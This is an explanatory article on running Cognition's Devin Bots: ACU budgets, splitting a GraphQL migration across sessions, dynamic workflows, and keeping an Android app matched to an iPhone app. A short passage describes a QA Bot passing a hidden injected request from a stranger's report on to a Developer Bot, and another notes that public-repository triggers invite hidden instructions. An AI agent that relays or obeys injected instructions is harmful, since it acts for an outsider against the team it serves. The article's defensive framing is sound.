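A job's use of Agent Compute Units (ACUs) depends on the number and complexity of Devin's actions, which include planning, reading code, running it and using a browser. Time on the virtual machine is usually a small part of the total. Windows sessions use about 9% more ACUs than Linux sessions. Mac sessions currently cost the same as Linux sessions, which Cognition calls a promotional price, so the Android Bot could run the iPhone app for comparison at no extra charge for the machine.

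Devin uses no ACUs while it waits for a reply or for tests to finish, except the small amount needed to keep its machine running. After five minutes of inactivity, a session normally goes to sleep and uses none. If a Bot's sessions follow the same rules, a question that nobody answers until Monday delays the project but costs very little. Because these rules cover sessions, it is unclear whether the Bot itself uses ACUs while it watches a project board. A customer can check this in the first week's usage.

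Cognition's billing guides list no separate price for Bots. Enterprise customers pay a rate per ACU set in their own contracts, which makes it hard for anyone else to estimate the cost in dollars. Individuals can buy the Pro plan for $20 a month or Max for $200, and the Teams plan costs at least $80. These plans include a usage allowance or prepaid credits instead of ACUs. On the Teams plan, automations draw on the team's shared credits and stop when the credits run out. If Bots work the same way, a small team should be careful with automatic top-ups, because running out of credits may be the only thing that stops a Bot overnight.

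In its December announcement, Cognition says it has made Devin sessions "up to" 40% more cost-efficient since September. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't justify cutting a budget by 40%. A week of the customer's own usage is a better basis for an estimate.

According to Shao, customers can measure a Bot's own budget against its results. Enterprise customers can also use a budget tree, a beta feature that an account team has to enable. The tree has the account budget at the top and up to two levels of smaller budgets below it. Each smaller budget covers one or more organisations, Cognition's term for the separate workspaces within a company's account. One example in the guide is a migration project with its own organisation and a limit of 5,000 ACUs a month, and a company could set up a Bot's project in the same way. The limit would then also cover spending by people in that organisation,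 but the Bot usage tab on the analytics pages should help to separate the two.

For example, the mobile department might have a budget of 5,000 ACUs a month. Under that budget, the Android Bot's project might have a limit of 2,000 and the iPhone team a limit of 3,500. Cognition allows these limits to total 5,500, but together the project and the team still can't spend more than 5,000.

The company expects the Bot to run 20 sessions a week that build features, at 15 ACUs each, and 12 that repair them, at 5 ACUs each. It allows another 40 ACUs a week for the Bot's own planning and reports. The total is 400 ACUs a week, or 1,600 in four weeks, which leaves 400 of the 2,000-ACU budget for mistakes and the last days of the month. At an invented rate of $2 per ACU, the full budget would cost $4,000.

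In the second week, the iPhone team redesigns its screens and someone moves all the matching cards to "Ready". The Bot runs 40 extra building sessions, which use 600 ACUs.

| Week | Expected use | Actual use | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 400 | 400 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 400 | 200 by midweek | 2,000 |

Halfway through the fourth week, the project reaches its limit. Running sessions go to sleep and new ones can't start until the next monthly period, which begins on the customer's billing date, not necessarily the first of the month. An administrator can raise the limit to 2,400 until the period ends, when it returns to 2,000.

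But by now the iPhone team has used 2,900 ACUs, so the department has only 100 left. At its normal pace, the Bot would use those in less than two days, and then Devin would stop for the iPhone engineers as well. The department's administrator can't raise the 5,000 limit; only someone who manages the account budget above it can. If the company had given the Bot 1,500 ACUs instead of 2,000, the two limits would have added up to exactly 5,000. The Bot would have stopped in the third week, but it couldn't have used up the iPhone team's share.

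The limit also doesn't show whether the money was well spent. In the original plan, the Bot uses 1,600 ACUs on 80 building sessions, or 20 ACUs for each finished feature if all 80 merge. If only 60 merge, each finished feature takes nearly 27 ACUs. This figure can rise even while the Bot stays within its monthly budget, so the company should watch both the figure and total spending. The company can also limit individual sessions, as coordinators already can with managed Devins, so that one stuck task doesn't use up a week's allowance.

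## Splitting the work among Devin agents and combining the results

Once a Bot has its goal, access and budget, it has to divide the goal into tasks for separate Devin sessions and later combine the results. The table compares Cognition's description of the coordinator's cycle for managed Devins with what the company has said about Bots.

| Step | Managed Devins | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Read the codebase | Documented | Inferred |
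| Group the work into packages | Documented, with an example | Documented, but not how Bots do it |
| Start a session for each package | Documented, with settings for each session | Documented, but the settings are an inference |
| Follow progress | Documented | Documented: Bots keep sessions going until the code is ready to merge |
| Resolve conflicts | Documented, but not the method | Inferred |
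| Combine the results | Documented | Inferred |

The 50-file migration from REST to GraphQL is the best illustration of the cycle, because Cognition has published a walkthrough of it.

### Grouping the 50 files

All 50 files request data through the same code, a REST client, and have to switch to a new GraphQL client. A page that shows a customer's name and latest order might make two REST requests and receive a full record each time, whereas a single GraphQL request can list only the fields the page needs. Converting a file may therefore mean restructuring it, which is hard to do with find-and-replace.

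Before splitting the work, the user asks Devin which files use the old client, how they group together, and where they depend on each other. The Ask Devin feature answers by searching the code, once someone has indexed the repository. In the walkthrough, the files fall into eight areas, six of them fully independent. The other two are Auth, which presumably handles sign-in, and Admin, which depends on Auth. If most areas had depended on each other, Cognition would have advised converting them in sequence.

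Suppose each file takes an agent ten minutes and the areas have the sizes below. Auth and Admin come from the walkthrough, and the rest is invented.

| Package | Files | Minutes | Can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auth | 5 | 50 | At once |
| Admin | 6 | 60 | After Auth merges |
| Orders | 9 | 90 | At once |
| Catalogue | 8 | 80 | At once |
| Messages | 7 | 70 | At once |
| Profile | 6 | 60 | At once |
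| Reports | 5 | 50 | At once |
| Search | 4 | 40 | At once |

One agent would need 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. If each package gets its own session, Orders takes the longest, at 90 minutes, but Admin finishes last because it can't start until people have reviewed and merged Auth. If that takes them 30 minutes, Admin can start after 80 minutes and finish after 140. Reviewing Auth as soon as it's ready would therefore save time, but giving Orders a second agent wouldn't.

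The coordinator could make the packages more equal by dividing an alphabetical list of files into eight, but several agents might then have to read the same order-handling code, and each might convert its part differently. In *When Parallelism Pays Off*, splitting files without regard to their connections cost more than using one agent and took just as long.

### What to settle before the sessions start

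In the walkthrough, the user creates a skill before any session starts. The skill is a set of reusable instructions for converting a file, which the user can write or ask Devin to draft. Cognition says the pull requests then look as if one developer wrote them all.

The skill should settle any choice that two sessions might make differently. For example, the old client might return nothing when a request fails, while the new one raises an error. One session might then show the customer a message, another might hide the error, and another might leave the page blank. The new client also has to be complete before the sessions start. Otherwise, eight agents may each find the same function missing and write their own version.

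The coordinator can give each child session its own prompt, playbook, tags and ACU limit. A prompt for the Orders package might read:

> Convert the nine files in the Orders folder to the new GraphQL client. Follow the migration skill. Don't edit anything outside the folder. If you need a change to the client itself, stop and tell the coordinator. Open one pull request, and list any API requests you couldn't convert.

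A playbook is a detailed prompt that the company saves for reuse. It could cover steps that apply to every migration, such as running the tests before opening a pull request. Tags are labels for finding sessions later. For example, all eight sessions might have the tag "graphql".

A child session can also start with a short summary of its parent session, a feature Cognition added before it launched Bots. A child that receives this summary doesn't start with quite the "clean slate" of the original managed Devins. When a person starts the child session, the summary appears in the message box, where they can remove it. Sessions that a coordinator starts may also receive the summary. It could explain why the company is giving up REST, but rules belong in the prompt or the skill because a short summary might omit them.

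In the walkthrough, Devin shows the user the proposed grouping and waits for approval. If automatic approval is off, a waiting session shows "Approve sessions" in the sidebar. The user should check that each of the 50 files appears in exactly one package and that Admin waits for Auth. The user can move a file now with a one-sentence instruction, but moving it an hour later could mean discarding the work of two sessions.

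Cognition documents this approval step for managed Devins. A team that wants the same step from a Bot can tell it in the brief to post its proposed grouping and wait for an answer. The Bot might overlook this instruction, as it might any other in a brief.

### Following the sessions

After the user approves the grouping, the six independent packages start together. The customer's plan limits how many sessions can run at once, so a small team may have to run them in two batches.

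The sidebar can sort sessions into Working, Ready, Blocked and Inactive, which separates sessions whose pull requests await review from those that need an answer. The coordinator can message a child session, put it to sleep or end it.

Suppose the Orders session finds that the refunds page makes a REST request with no GraphQL equivalent. The coordinator could tell the session to leave that page unchanged and mention it in the pull request. If an engineer can add the missing query by tomorrow, the coordinator could put the session to sleep until then. If the company is about to remove refunds from the app and the session has no other work, the coordinator could end the session.

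If the Reports package needs the same missing query, the coordinator can pass on the answer before the Reports agent devises its own workaround. This is an advantage over eight unconnected sessions, but it depends on the coordinator recognising that Reports has the same problem.

Each session opens its own pull request, so a problem in Messages needn't delay Search. People can merge most of the pull requests in any order, but Auth has to come before Admin. Cognition recommends running every CI check after each merge. If a full run takes 15 minutes, eight merges add two hours, though some runs can happen while Admin is still in progress.

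After all eight merges, a follow-up session removes the unused code. This has to come last because removing the old client while Admin still used it would break every page in Admin.

Devin can also split a large change into a stack, an ordered series of pull requests that each build on the one before. Cognition's documentation describes stacks as a way to make large changes easier to review. Admin might be able to start early by building on Auth's unmerged code, but changes to Auth during review could then create more work for Admin.

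### When two agents edit the same file

The walkthrough has no rule for two sessions that edit the same file. Cognition says the coordinator resolves conflicts but doesn't explain how. Git's usual process for handling conflicts shows what the coordinator has to deal with.

Suppose the Orders and Profile sessions both edit a file of shared settings, and Orders merges first. When Profile merges, git compares both versions with the one they started from. Git keeps both changes if the sessions edited different parts of the file, but if they edited the same lines, it stops the merge until the conflict is resolved. Resolving the conflict is sometimes easy, for example when each agent added an entry at the end of the same list and the project needs both.

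The worst case is an incompatibility that git doesn't detect. Suppose a shared function sets how long the app waits for the server, in seconds. The Orders agent changes the unit to milliseconds and updates every existing use. Meanwhile, the Profile agent adds a request with a limit of 30, meaning 30 seconds. Both pull requests pass their tests and merge without a conflict. The app then waits only 30 milliseconds for the server to send a customer's profile, so the profile page almost never loads.

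Running the checks after each merge may catch this mistake, as long as a test loads the profile page with a realistic delay. It's safer to let only one session edit the shared file and have the others send that session their requests. If two sessions have already edited the file, the second should usually be the one to add the first one's change to its code and test everything again, because it knows what its own change was for. The coordinator can tell it what the first session intended.

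### Coordination by script

A coordinator that decides what to do as results arrive can respond to surprises, such as the missing refunds query, but it can also miss a package or handle the same job differently next month. *Dynamic Workflows* (Sizikov, 2026) describes this problem in GitHub Copilot, another coding tool. Agents follow instructions well but still fail occasionally, and when an agent improvises the coordination, colleagues have no good way to share and reuse it.

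Devin splits work among agents using a dynamic workflow, which Cognition's *Devin Dynamic Workflows* defines as a deterministic Python script that directs a team of Devin agents. Devin writes the script, which sets which agents run, in what order, and with what instructions. "Deterministic" means that the same results always lead to the same next step, though the agents' own work can still vary.

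A workflow for the migration might have these steps:

1. Start one agent for each package except Admin. Each agent returns a link to its pull request, a list of files it converted and a list of files it couldn't convert.
2. Check that the lists account for all 44 files.
3. Start a new agent for each unconverted file, and include the previous agent's explanation in its prompt.
4. Start an agent to test the combined result.

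Admin can follow in a second run after Auth merges.

The check in step 2 is easy because each agent has to return its answer in a format the script specifies. With ordinary managed Devins, the coordinator might have to find the same information in seven differently worded messages. An answer in the right format can still be wrong, though. An agent could list a file as converted after changing only half of it, so the workflow still needs step 4.

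Cognition records the result of every agent in a workflow. If the budget runs out after five packages, the script reads those five results from the record when the run resumes and runs only the unfinished work. This saves time and money, but the recorded results may be out of date. For example, code that passed its tests may now fail if someone has since changed the GraphQL client.

| | Managed Devins | Dynamic workflow |
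|---|---|---|
| What decides the next step | The coordinator, as results arrive | A script that Devin wrote beforehand |
| An unexpected problem | The coordinator can change the plan | Someone may have to stop the run and revise the script |
| After an interruption | The coordinator works out what is left | The script reuses recorded results |
| Approval | Off by default | On by default |

By default, each agent in a workflow runs as a separate session on its own virtual machine. The workflow runs in the background, so the user can still talk to the main session, ask for a progress summary or stop the run. Stopping it cancels the script and puts the remaining child sessions to sleep, but the recorded work stays available. On enterprise accounts, an administrator must first turn workflows on.

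Cognition advises against workflows for one or two independent sessions, small jobs with steps in a fixed order, and tasks whose parts depend heavily on each other. It also recommends ordinary tools for mechanical changes. If 45 of the 50 files used exactly the same request, a codemod (a program that rewrites code by fixed rules) could convert them in seconds, and the company could then use agents for the other five.

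Other companies have made similar products. GitHub's *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (2026) gives the example of investigating a service failure. A script collects the logs, assigns agents to examine different systems, and combines their findings. Vonk's *Dynamic workflows* (2026) explains that in Claude Code, results go into the script's variables instead of filling up the main agent's conversation. Anthropic had to change the word that starts a workflow in Claude Code from "workflow" to "ultracode", because people who used "workflow" in ordinary sentences were accidentally starting many agents.

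Workflows are available in any Devin session, which probably includes sessions that a Bot starts. They suit a large batch of work with known steps. An Android Bot could use one to convert 50 screens, but it would still have to decide what to do when the iPhone team releases something unexpected.

### Dividing work by role

A team can also divide work by role. For example, the company could use Cognition's QA template to create a Bot that tests the Android app every night, set up a Developer Bot to fix the problems the first Bot finds, and let the two message each other.

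One night, the QA Bot tries to pay with a card the bank declines, and the app gets stuck on a loading symbol. The QA Bot sends the Developer Bot the app version, the steps that caused the fault, what should have happened, and a recording. The Developer Bot starts a Devin session to fix the fault. When the pull request is ready, the QA Bot repeats the same steps on the new version.

The agent that wrote the payment code may have assumed that every card works, and may test it only with cards that do. A separate tester is more likely to try a card that doesn't. But if both Bots use the same model, they may overlook the same problems. Separate roles also allow each Bot to have narrower access. The QA Bot needs to run the app and report faults, but not to change the code.

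Every handover can lose information, though. If the QA Bot writes only "payment screen freezes", the Developer Bot may test a valid card, see the payment go through and close the report. The QA Bot then finds the fault again the next night, and the cycle could repeat for a week. The company can prevent this by requiring every report to list the exact steps that trigger the fault, and by having the Bots ask a person after two failed attempts to agree.

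The Bots can also pass each other instructions that neither should follow. If the QA Bot reads reports from strangers, it might copy the hidden request for a penguin into its message to the Developer Bot. The Developer Bot might then trust the request more because it came from another Bot on its team.

### Choosing models for planning and routine work

Shao reports that Devin Bots send routine code to cheaper models. An example with invented prices shows why a stronger model might be worth using for planning. A strong model costs $2 to plan the migration and $4 to convert each of the eight packages, while a cheaper model costs a quarter as much.

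| Arrangement | Planning | Converting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model for everything | $2.00 | $32.00 | $34.00 |
| Strong for planning, cheap for converting | $2.00 | $8.00 | $10.00 |
| Same, but the strong model redoes two packages | $2.00 | $16.00 | $18.00 |
| Cheap model for everything | $0.50 | $8.00 | $8.50 |

The cheaper planner saves $1.50, but if it groups the files so badly that all eight packages need converting again, redoing them costs another $8. It therefore saves money on average only if the share of plans it ruins is less than about 20 percentage points higher than the more expensive planner's. This doesn't count the time engineers would spend reviewing the first eight pull requests before discovering the problem.

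Devin can also mix models within a single session. Devin Fusion pairs a strong lead model with a cheaper "sidekick", and a separate option called Adaptive selects a model for each task. Cognition documents both for its command-line tool, and Fusion is also available for cloud sessions. In principle, a coordinator could manage several sessions that each use Fusion.

Cognition advertises that mixing models gives "frontier performance for up to 60% less," which would reduce the cost of the $34 migration to as little as $13.60. In December, the company also claimed that sessions are up to 40% more cost-efficient. The two figures may include some of the same savings, so adding them could overstate the total. If 40% more cost-efficient means 40% more work for the same money, the same work costs about 29% less.

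In July, Cognition published a post about SWE-1.7, one of its own models, titled "Frontier Intelligence at a Fraction of the Cost". Cognition now recommends SWE-2 for cloud sessions started from the command line, though customers can also choose a stronger setting. Shortly before the Bot launch, Devin's Ultra mode used Fable 5.1 from Anthropic and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI.

People on the Pro, Max and Teams plans can charge Devin's use of GPT models to certain ChatGPT subscriptions. When they do, cloud Fusion uses GPT models for both the lead and the sidekick. This may save money, but it gives up the mix of models from different companies that Wu describes as Cognition's advantage.

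Subagents inside the command-line tool aren't managed Devins and follow different rules. A general-purpose subagent uses the same model as the agent that started it, so a user who chooses an expensive model pays for it again with each one. Subagents that only read code use a separate default model. A user can also define a custom subagent that uses a cheaper model and can still edit files. Cognition says that subagents improve coding performance and reduce cost in its own measurements, but warns that starting many of them costs more.

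### How a split goes wrong

Duplicated work often shows up in the lists of changed files. If Orders and Profile both edit the same file, the coordinator should find out why. The agents may also duplicate work in different files, for example by each writing a function that displays prices. Searching the open pull requests for new functions with similar names can reveal this. When a Bot handles bug reports, two sessions with the same error message are probably fixing the same bug.

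Incompatible assumptions are harder to see, which is consistent with Yan's argument about conflicting decisions. The clearest sign is a pair of pull requests that pass their tests separately but fail together. To catch the problem earlier, the coordinator can ask every session to list its assumptions before it writes much code. If Orders uses milliseconds for times and Profile uses seconds, the coordinator can send a message to correct one of them. A dynamic workflow could require the list in each answer.

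A stuck agent may look busy. ACU use helps to distinguish it from an agent that is waiting, which uses almost none.

| ACU use | New code | Status | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Yes | Working | Normal progress |
| Rising | No | Working | The agent is repeating failed attempts |
| Flat | No | Blocked | The agent needs an answer |
| Flat | No | Working | A long test is running |

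These are rules of thumb. An agent that has just started may use ACUs for a while as it reads the code, so the coordinator shouldn't interrupt it after five minutes. If the agent has used half the session's ACU limit and still written no code, the coordinator can send new information, such as the location of a missing file. Telling the agent to try harder is unlikely to help. If the new information doesn't help either, a new session may do better, especially if its prompt explains what the previous agent tried.

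When several sessions ask the same question, the coordinator's instructions probably have a gap. The coordinator should answer every session and add the answer to the skill before starting more sessions.

If sessions in a batch fail, Devin can compare them with successful ones and suggest improvements to the playbook. Cognition recommends asking specific questions, such as "What caused the test failures in this session?", instead of "What happened?"

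## Keeping a project going for weeks, with an Android app as the example

An Android app that has to match an iPhone app has no final task, unlike the GraphQL migration, which ends when the last session removes the old client. The iPhone team may change the checkout in week six, long after the session that built the Android checkout went to sleep. A new session then has to build the Android version of the change. To do that, it has to find out what the company wants, what the company has already decided and what other agents are currently doing.

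### What has to survive between tasks

A Bot has its own memory, but some of this information is safer elsewhere. The Android team could store it like this:

| What must survive | Example | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Match the iPhone app, but put correct payments first | The Bot's brief |
| Decisions | The app stores prices in cents, as whole numbers | The repository |
| Unfinished work | The refund screen is waiting for a server change | The project board and the pull request |
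| Preferences | Priya wants small questions in one message a day | The Bot's memory |

Decisions about the code belong in the repository because every session can read them there, even if the Bot doesn't pass them on. For example, if the team has decided that the app sends prices to the server in cents, a session that hasn't read that decision might write code that sends 4.99 instead of 499, and a customer might be charged four cents. The repository's history also shows who changed a decision and when.

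The state of unfinished work is the easiest thing to lose. A session that stops halfway leaves an open pull request, but the reason it stopped may appear only in that session's history. The brief could require the Bot to put a note on the card whenever work stops, such as "Refunds need a server change. Priya expects it on Thursday." Another session could then continue without investigating the problem again.

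### Memory and skills

Devin Memory saves preferences, corrections and lessons from a project as notes that carry across sessions, and a process called Dreaming keeps the notes organised. Cognition documents both as features of Devin. Bots have their own rules for refining their memory each night, so they probably use a version of the same system. If a colleague tells the Bot on Tuesday that the company says "basket" and never "cart", Wednesday's sessions should use "basket".

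Cognition's *Introducing Auto-Triage* shows more clearly how a long memory helps. Auto-Triage is a persistent Devin session that watches a Slack channel for reports of faults. It keeps a record of past investigations, recurring problems and whom to tell about each kind. When a known fault sets off new alerts, Devin can connect them to the earlier discussion and avoid a second investigation. Similarly, if sign-in breaks for a second time after an iPhone change, the Android Bot could start by checking for the cause of the first failure.

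Teams could also store instructions in a feature called Knowledge, but Cognition is retiring it and automatically converting existing notes to skills. Devin used a Knowledge note when the work matched the note's trigger, or every time if the note was pinned to the repository. It loads the converted skills based on their descriptions, so a skill described as "Android advice" may load at the wrong time or not at all. "Use when porting an iPhone payment screen" is a clearer description. A rule that always applies, like the one about cents, is safer in AGENTS.md.

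The migrated skills are stored in plugins that Devin manages, outside the customer's repositories. Teams can also commit skills to a repository themselves, which suits the Android project better because one pull request can then change both a rule and the code it applies to.

### Saved state between runs

Some records need to be more exact than an agent's memory. For example, the Bot needs a complete list of the iPhone changes it has already dealt with.

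A Preflight script, which checks events for an automation, can keep such a record. Cognition gives the script a file of up to 64 KiB that lasts from one run to the next. The script reads the file, looks for anything new, and writes back what the next run will need. For the Android app, the file could hold the identifier of the last iPhone change the script saw. If the script crashes, the file doesn't change, so the next run starts from the same place. Cognition describes these scripts for automations in general, but bots can create automations, so they can probably use the scripts too. Cognition is still rolling the scripts out.

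The script can still lose work if its author isn't careful. Suppose it finds 14 changes that the iPhone team merged before a holiday. By default, an automation starts work on at most 10 new items per run and discards the other four. If the script has saved the 14th change as its place, the Bot will never port those four. The script should hand over 10 changes, save the 10th as its place, and leave the rest for the next run. Customers can raise the limit up to 50.

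A failed port can be lost in much the same way, because the script saves its place when it hands over a change, before anyone knows whether the port will work. Cognition therefore provides a second file that shows whether earlier items succeeded, failed or are still running. The script can use this file to hand over the failed items again.

The "Clear state" command is also risky. It erases both the saved file and the record of which items the automation has handled, so the script may start again with iPhone changes from months ago.

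### Sleeping, waking and watching for changes

Sessions usually sleep after five idle minutes. Some, such as those on Windows machines, sleep after 30, and enterprise customers can ask for any timeout from five minutes to two hours. A sleeping session wakes when someone sends it a message. According to Cognition, opening a preview of the app on a sleeping machine also wakes the machine, so a reviewer can look at Friday's work on Monday without restarting anything.

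A sleeping session can't detect when a test finishes, so something has to wake it. If a long test should finish by 8:00 p.m., the coordinator of a group of managed Devins can set itself a reminder for 8:10. Bots probably do something similar.

Schedules and events can start work even when no session is waiting for it. A user can ask a Bot in chat to do a task at a set time or whenever a certain event happens, and the Bot creates the automation and lists it in its settings. Cognition documents this specifically for Bots. Schedules can repeat hourly, daily or weekly, or run only once. A one-time schedule is useful for a reminder like "On Thursday afternoon, check whether the refund change is ready."

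For iPhone changes, the company could use a GitHub trigger that fires on every push of new code to a branch, including when someone merges a pull request into the main branch. The automation has to name the repository. By default, GitHub triggers work only on private repositories, because anyone can comment on a public one and might include hidden instructions.

A daily schedule in the same automation would catch any push that the trigger missed. The same change might then arrive twice, so the script should label each change with its git identifier. The automation handles each label only once.

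An automation can filter events with a script or an LLM, but not both. The LLM filter is a small language model that checks whether each event matches a description, such as "changes that a customer could notice". It processes each event separately, with no memory of earlier ones, so it can't check whether the Bot has already ported a change. A script can check this, skip changes that affect only the iPhone app's own tests, and split one event into several pieces of work, which helps when a single push contains five changes. A script is the better choice here, since a session can still decide that Android doesn't need a particular change.

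The automation can either start a new session for each change or send every change to one long-running session. The long-running session would remember earlier ports, but it might lose focus, as in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. It is probably better to start a new session for each port and keep the shared rules in the repository.

Without a queue, every change starts a session immediately. A company that wants to port only two changes at a time can turn on queueing, but it should choose the queue length carefully because the automation drops changes that don't fit. With two changes running and five waiting in a full queue, for example, it drops the eighth. The daily run should compare the iPhone changes with the cards on the project board to find dropped changes, which won't have cards. New automations also have no spending limit per session, so someone has to set one.

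### Stopping for a person

Cognition's launch entry doesn't define when a Bot counts as blocked, but the documentation gives examples for ordinary sessions. A session may have to wait for someone to approve a new skill, a playbook, a batch of child sessions or access to a website. If a session has its own Slack channel, a label in the channel shows whether Devin is working, blocked or done.

Agents recognise a missing permission more easily than a lack of progress, because they can always try one more thing. The brief can set a limit, such as "If the same test fails three times, stop and tell us what you tried."

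Questions can come from the Bot's own Slack account or by text message. Sessions that an automation started can offer clickable answers, according to Cognition. In Microsoft Teams, a simple question with up to three possible answers appears with a button for each, and in Slack, answers too long for a button appear in a list. Cognition documents the buttons for Devin, and Bots may have them too. Someone can then answer from a phone on the way to work, as long as the question makes sense without opening the code. "How should I handle instalments?" doesn't. This does:

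> The iPhone app now lets customers pay in three instalments. The payment company's Android software doesn't support this yet. Should I (a) leave instalments out for now, (b) open the payment company's web page inside the app, or (c) wait for their update? I'm carrying on with the rest of the checkout.

If the Bot asks this at five on Friday afternoon and Priya answers at nine on Monday morning, work on the instalments stops for 64 hours, but everything else can continue. A question about whether family members share an account would hold up work on every screen that uses the account record. The Bot should first ask the questions that block the most work, preferably early enough for Priya to answer before the weekend.

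Whoever writes the brief could tell the Bot to make its best guess on choices that are easy to undo, and to list each guess in the pull request. Someone can change a wrong icon in a minute, but a wrong guess about how to store customers' addresses may affect thousands of records before anyone notices.

Unanswered questions can also hold up unrelated work. In an automation that allows two runs at a time, a run stops counting toward the limit once its session has finished and is waiting for new instructions. A session that stops to ask a question may still count, so two unanswered questions could stop every port. The Bot could use a one-time schedule to ask again the next morning, then ask someone else if there is still no answer.

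Shortly before the Bot launch, Cognition also made sessions continue promptly after someone approves a permission request. Previously, a session could stay idle until its timer ran out, even after the approval.

### Building the first Android version

Shao only outlines the Android example. The steps below are reconstructed from features that Cognition documents, mostly for ordinary Devin sessions, and the numbers are invented.

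The Bot needs a list of what the iPhone app does. A session on a Mac can read the code and run the app in the iOS Simulator, Apple's simulated iPhone. Suppose the session finds 50 screens. For each one, the list should include what customers can do there, what the screen requests from the server, which Apple features it uses, and which version of the iPhone code the session looked at.

Some features don't have a screen, such as a reminder that arrives the day before a delivery or a discount that applies only when someone opens the app from an email. A person who knows the app well should read the list before anyone builds from it. If the list omits the delivery reminder, the agents won't build it and no test will fail.

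The next step is to build the parts that many screens share, including sign-in, the account record, prices and the code that contacts the server. This might take a week, because most of these parts depend on each other. One session can then build a complete screen for the team to correct, and the corrected version becomes the pattern for the skill.

Agents can now build the other screens in parallel, grouped by the code they share. The company's budget allows 20 building sessions a week, so 50 screens take two and a half weeks if each needs one session.

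The iPhone team keeps working during those three and a half weeks. If it merges seven changes a week that Android also needs, about 24 arrive before the first Android version is ready. If every session copies the iPhone app as it was on the first day, the Bot still has all 24 to port afterwards. If each session instead copies the current version of its screen, it includes earlier changes to that screen without extra work. Only changes to finished screens then need a separate port, about nine if the changes are spread evenly. At two days per port, avoiding the other 15 saves about 30 days of agent work. However, two neighbouring screens may match different versions of the iPhone app, so the list needs to record the version for each.

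Each session should test its screen on an Android emulator. The company can describe the emulator in a blueprint, the file that sets up a session's machine, so no agent has to install it. Cognition says emulators now start with hardware acceleration on the first try, so tests shouldn't have to run on a slow emulator. Devin can use adb, Android's command-line tool for controlling a phone, to install the app and record the test.

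A useful test covers things the iPhone version never had to handle, such as Android's system-wide Back action. An agent that copies an iPhone payment screen may not consider what should happen if someone goes back during a payment. An emulator is also a poor guide to how the app performs on a cheap phone, or whether a manufacturer's battery saver blocks its notifications, so someone should test both on real phones before the release.

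### Keeping up with the iPhone app

The brief lets the Bot take work only from the "Ready" column, so each iPhone change should first produce a card. One change might go like this:

1. On Tuesday, the iPhone team merges a feature that lets customers save a second delivery address. The push triggers the automation, and its script finds one new change.
2. A short session reads the change and adds a card under "Proposed". The card says that the feature affects the checkout and profile screens and needs no server change.
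3. On Wednesday, Priya moves the card to "Ready". If the board is in Linear or Jira, two common issue trackers, the move can trigger a second automation.
4. A new session reads the iPhone change, the two Android screens and the skill. It builds the feature, tests it on the emulator and opens a pull request.
5. After someone reviews and merges the port, the Bot updates the feature list with the iPhone version that both screens now match.

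Suppose seven changes a week need porting and each takes an agent two days. One agent working seven days a week ports 3.5 of them, so the backlog grows by 3.5 a week. After four weeks, 14 changes are waiting, and a change that arrives that day will wait four weeks before the agent starts it.

Two agents can port seven changes a week, which is just enough to keep up but leaves no time to recover from delays. If one port takes a week instead of two days, the agents fall two and a half changes behind and stay behind until the iPhone team has a week with fewer changes. A third agent would clear that backlog in five days. Since Cognition charges mainly for the work Devin does, a third agent that is often idle shouldn't cost much more. The company still needs someone with time to review seven ports a week.

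Extra agents help only if the changes are independent. Suppose four of the seven affect the checkout every week, and each builds on the one before. Porting them one after another takes eight days, so the Android checkout falls a day further behind each week, even if the Bot has ten agents. Porting the four together might take only five days, because the agent can skip the intermediate versions and build the final one. Android customers would then get the first of the four changes a few days later than if it were ported separately.

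### Apple-only features and reversed changes

Apple Pay was an easy case because Google Pay does the same job. Live Activities, which can show the progress of a delivery on a locked iPhone, are harder. A notification that updates itself would give Android customers most of the information, but it wouldn't look or behave the same. An agent might leave the feature out without mentioning it, or spend days on a poor imitation.

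The company should keep a table of Apple features, each with its Android equivalent or the reason there is none. A script can check the table by searching the iPhone code for the names of Apple libraries and reporting any that the table is missing. If the library for Live Activities first appears in week five, the Bot can ask what to do before a session starts building anything.

A reversed change is more likely to waste work. Suppose the iPhone team merges a new home screen on Monday, customers hate it, and the team restores the old one a week later. If the Android port is already finished, the Bot has to undo two days of work. If the port is still under way, the session can stop, and if it hasn't started, the Bot can close the card. Before a port starts, and again before anyone merges it, the Bot should check that the current iPhone app still includes the change.

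This check won't detect a feature that the company turns off without changing the code. Many apps have server settings that control which customers see a feature. Someone can switch off the new home screen there without a push to trigger the automation. A daily script could compare these settings with the previous day's copy and report any differences.

The iPhone team may also bring the home screen back a month later. The automation treats this as new work if the script gives each change its own git identifier. Without one, the automation recognises items by their contents, so it would skip a second item that contains only "New home screen" as a duplicate. The daily comparison with the project board would reveal the missing port, as long as it checks identifiers as well as titles.

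### Outdated memory and slow drift

Suppose Priya moves to another team in week five. The Bot still has her recorded as the person who decides about server changes, so it keeps sending her questions. She forwards them for a while, then stops reading them. Work that needs server changes stalls, even though nothing has failed.

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, whose saved memories tended to become incorrect or irrelevant over time. Cognition advises customers to keep Knowledge notes relevant and up to date, which is good advice for skills too. Devin can also merge duplicate notes and resolve conflicts between them when someone asks. But the note about Priya may be the only one about server changes. If so, it has no duplicates or conflicts, and tidying the notes won't reveal that it is wrong.

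A better check is to ask the Bot ten questions about the project once a month, such as who approves server changes, which features are out of scope and what each unfinished task is waiting for. A new session then answers the same questions using only the repository and the project board. If the Bot says refunds are still waiting for a server change but the board shows that the change was finished in week four, the Bot's memory is out of date. If the new session can't answer a question, the team probably forgot to write down a decision. Adding a date and a link to the original message to each decision also helps people see whether it still applies.

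Slow drift is harder to notice because each port may look fine. One port might slightly change the wording of an error message, and another might sort orders by payment date when the iPhone app sorts them by delivery date. Both pass their tests because the tests check what the agent intended to build on Android. If one port in 20 leaves a small difference that nobody catches, seven ports a week produce about 18 differences in a year.

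The company has to test the two apps together to find them. Once a month, one session could run the iPhone app in the iOS Simulator while another runs the Android app on an emulator. Both use identical test accounts and carry out the same ten tasks, such as changing an address or cancelling an order. A third session compares the recordings and the requests each app sent to the server. The requests matter because two screens can look the same while one app saves a new address and the other only displays it.

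The tasks should change each month, or the comparison will keep missing the same parts of the app. The company also needs a list of deliberate differences, so that the Bot doesn't report Google Pay as a fault every month. When the apps differ in a way that isn't on the list, the Bot shouldn't assume that the Android app is wrong. If the iPhone app adds tax twice to a cancelled order, the Bot's brief is to report the fault instead of copying it.

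## Checking the work before it is merged

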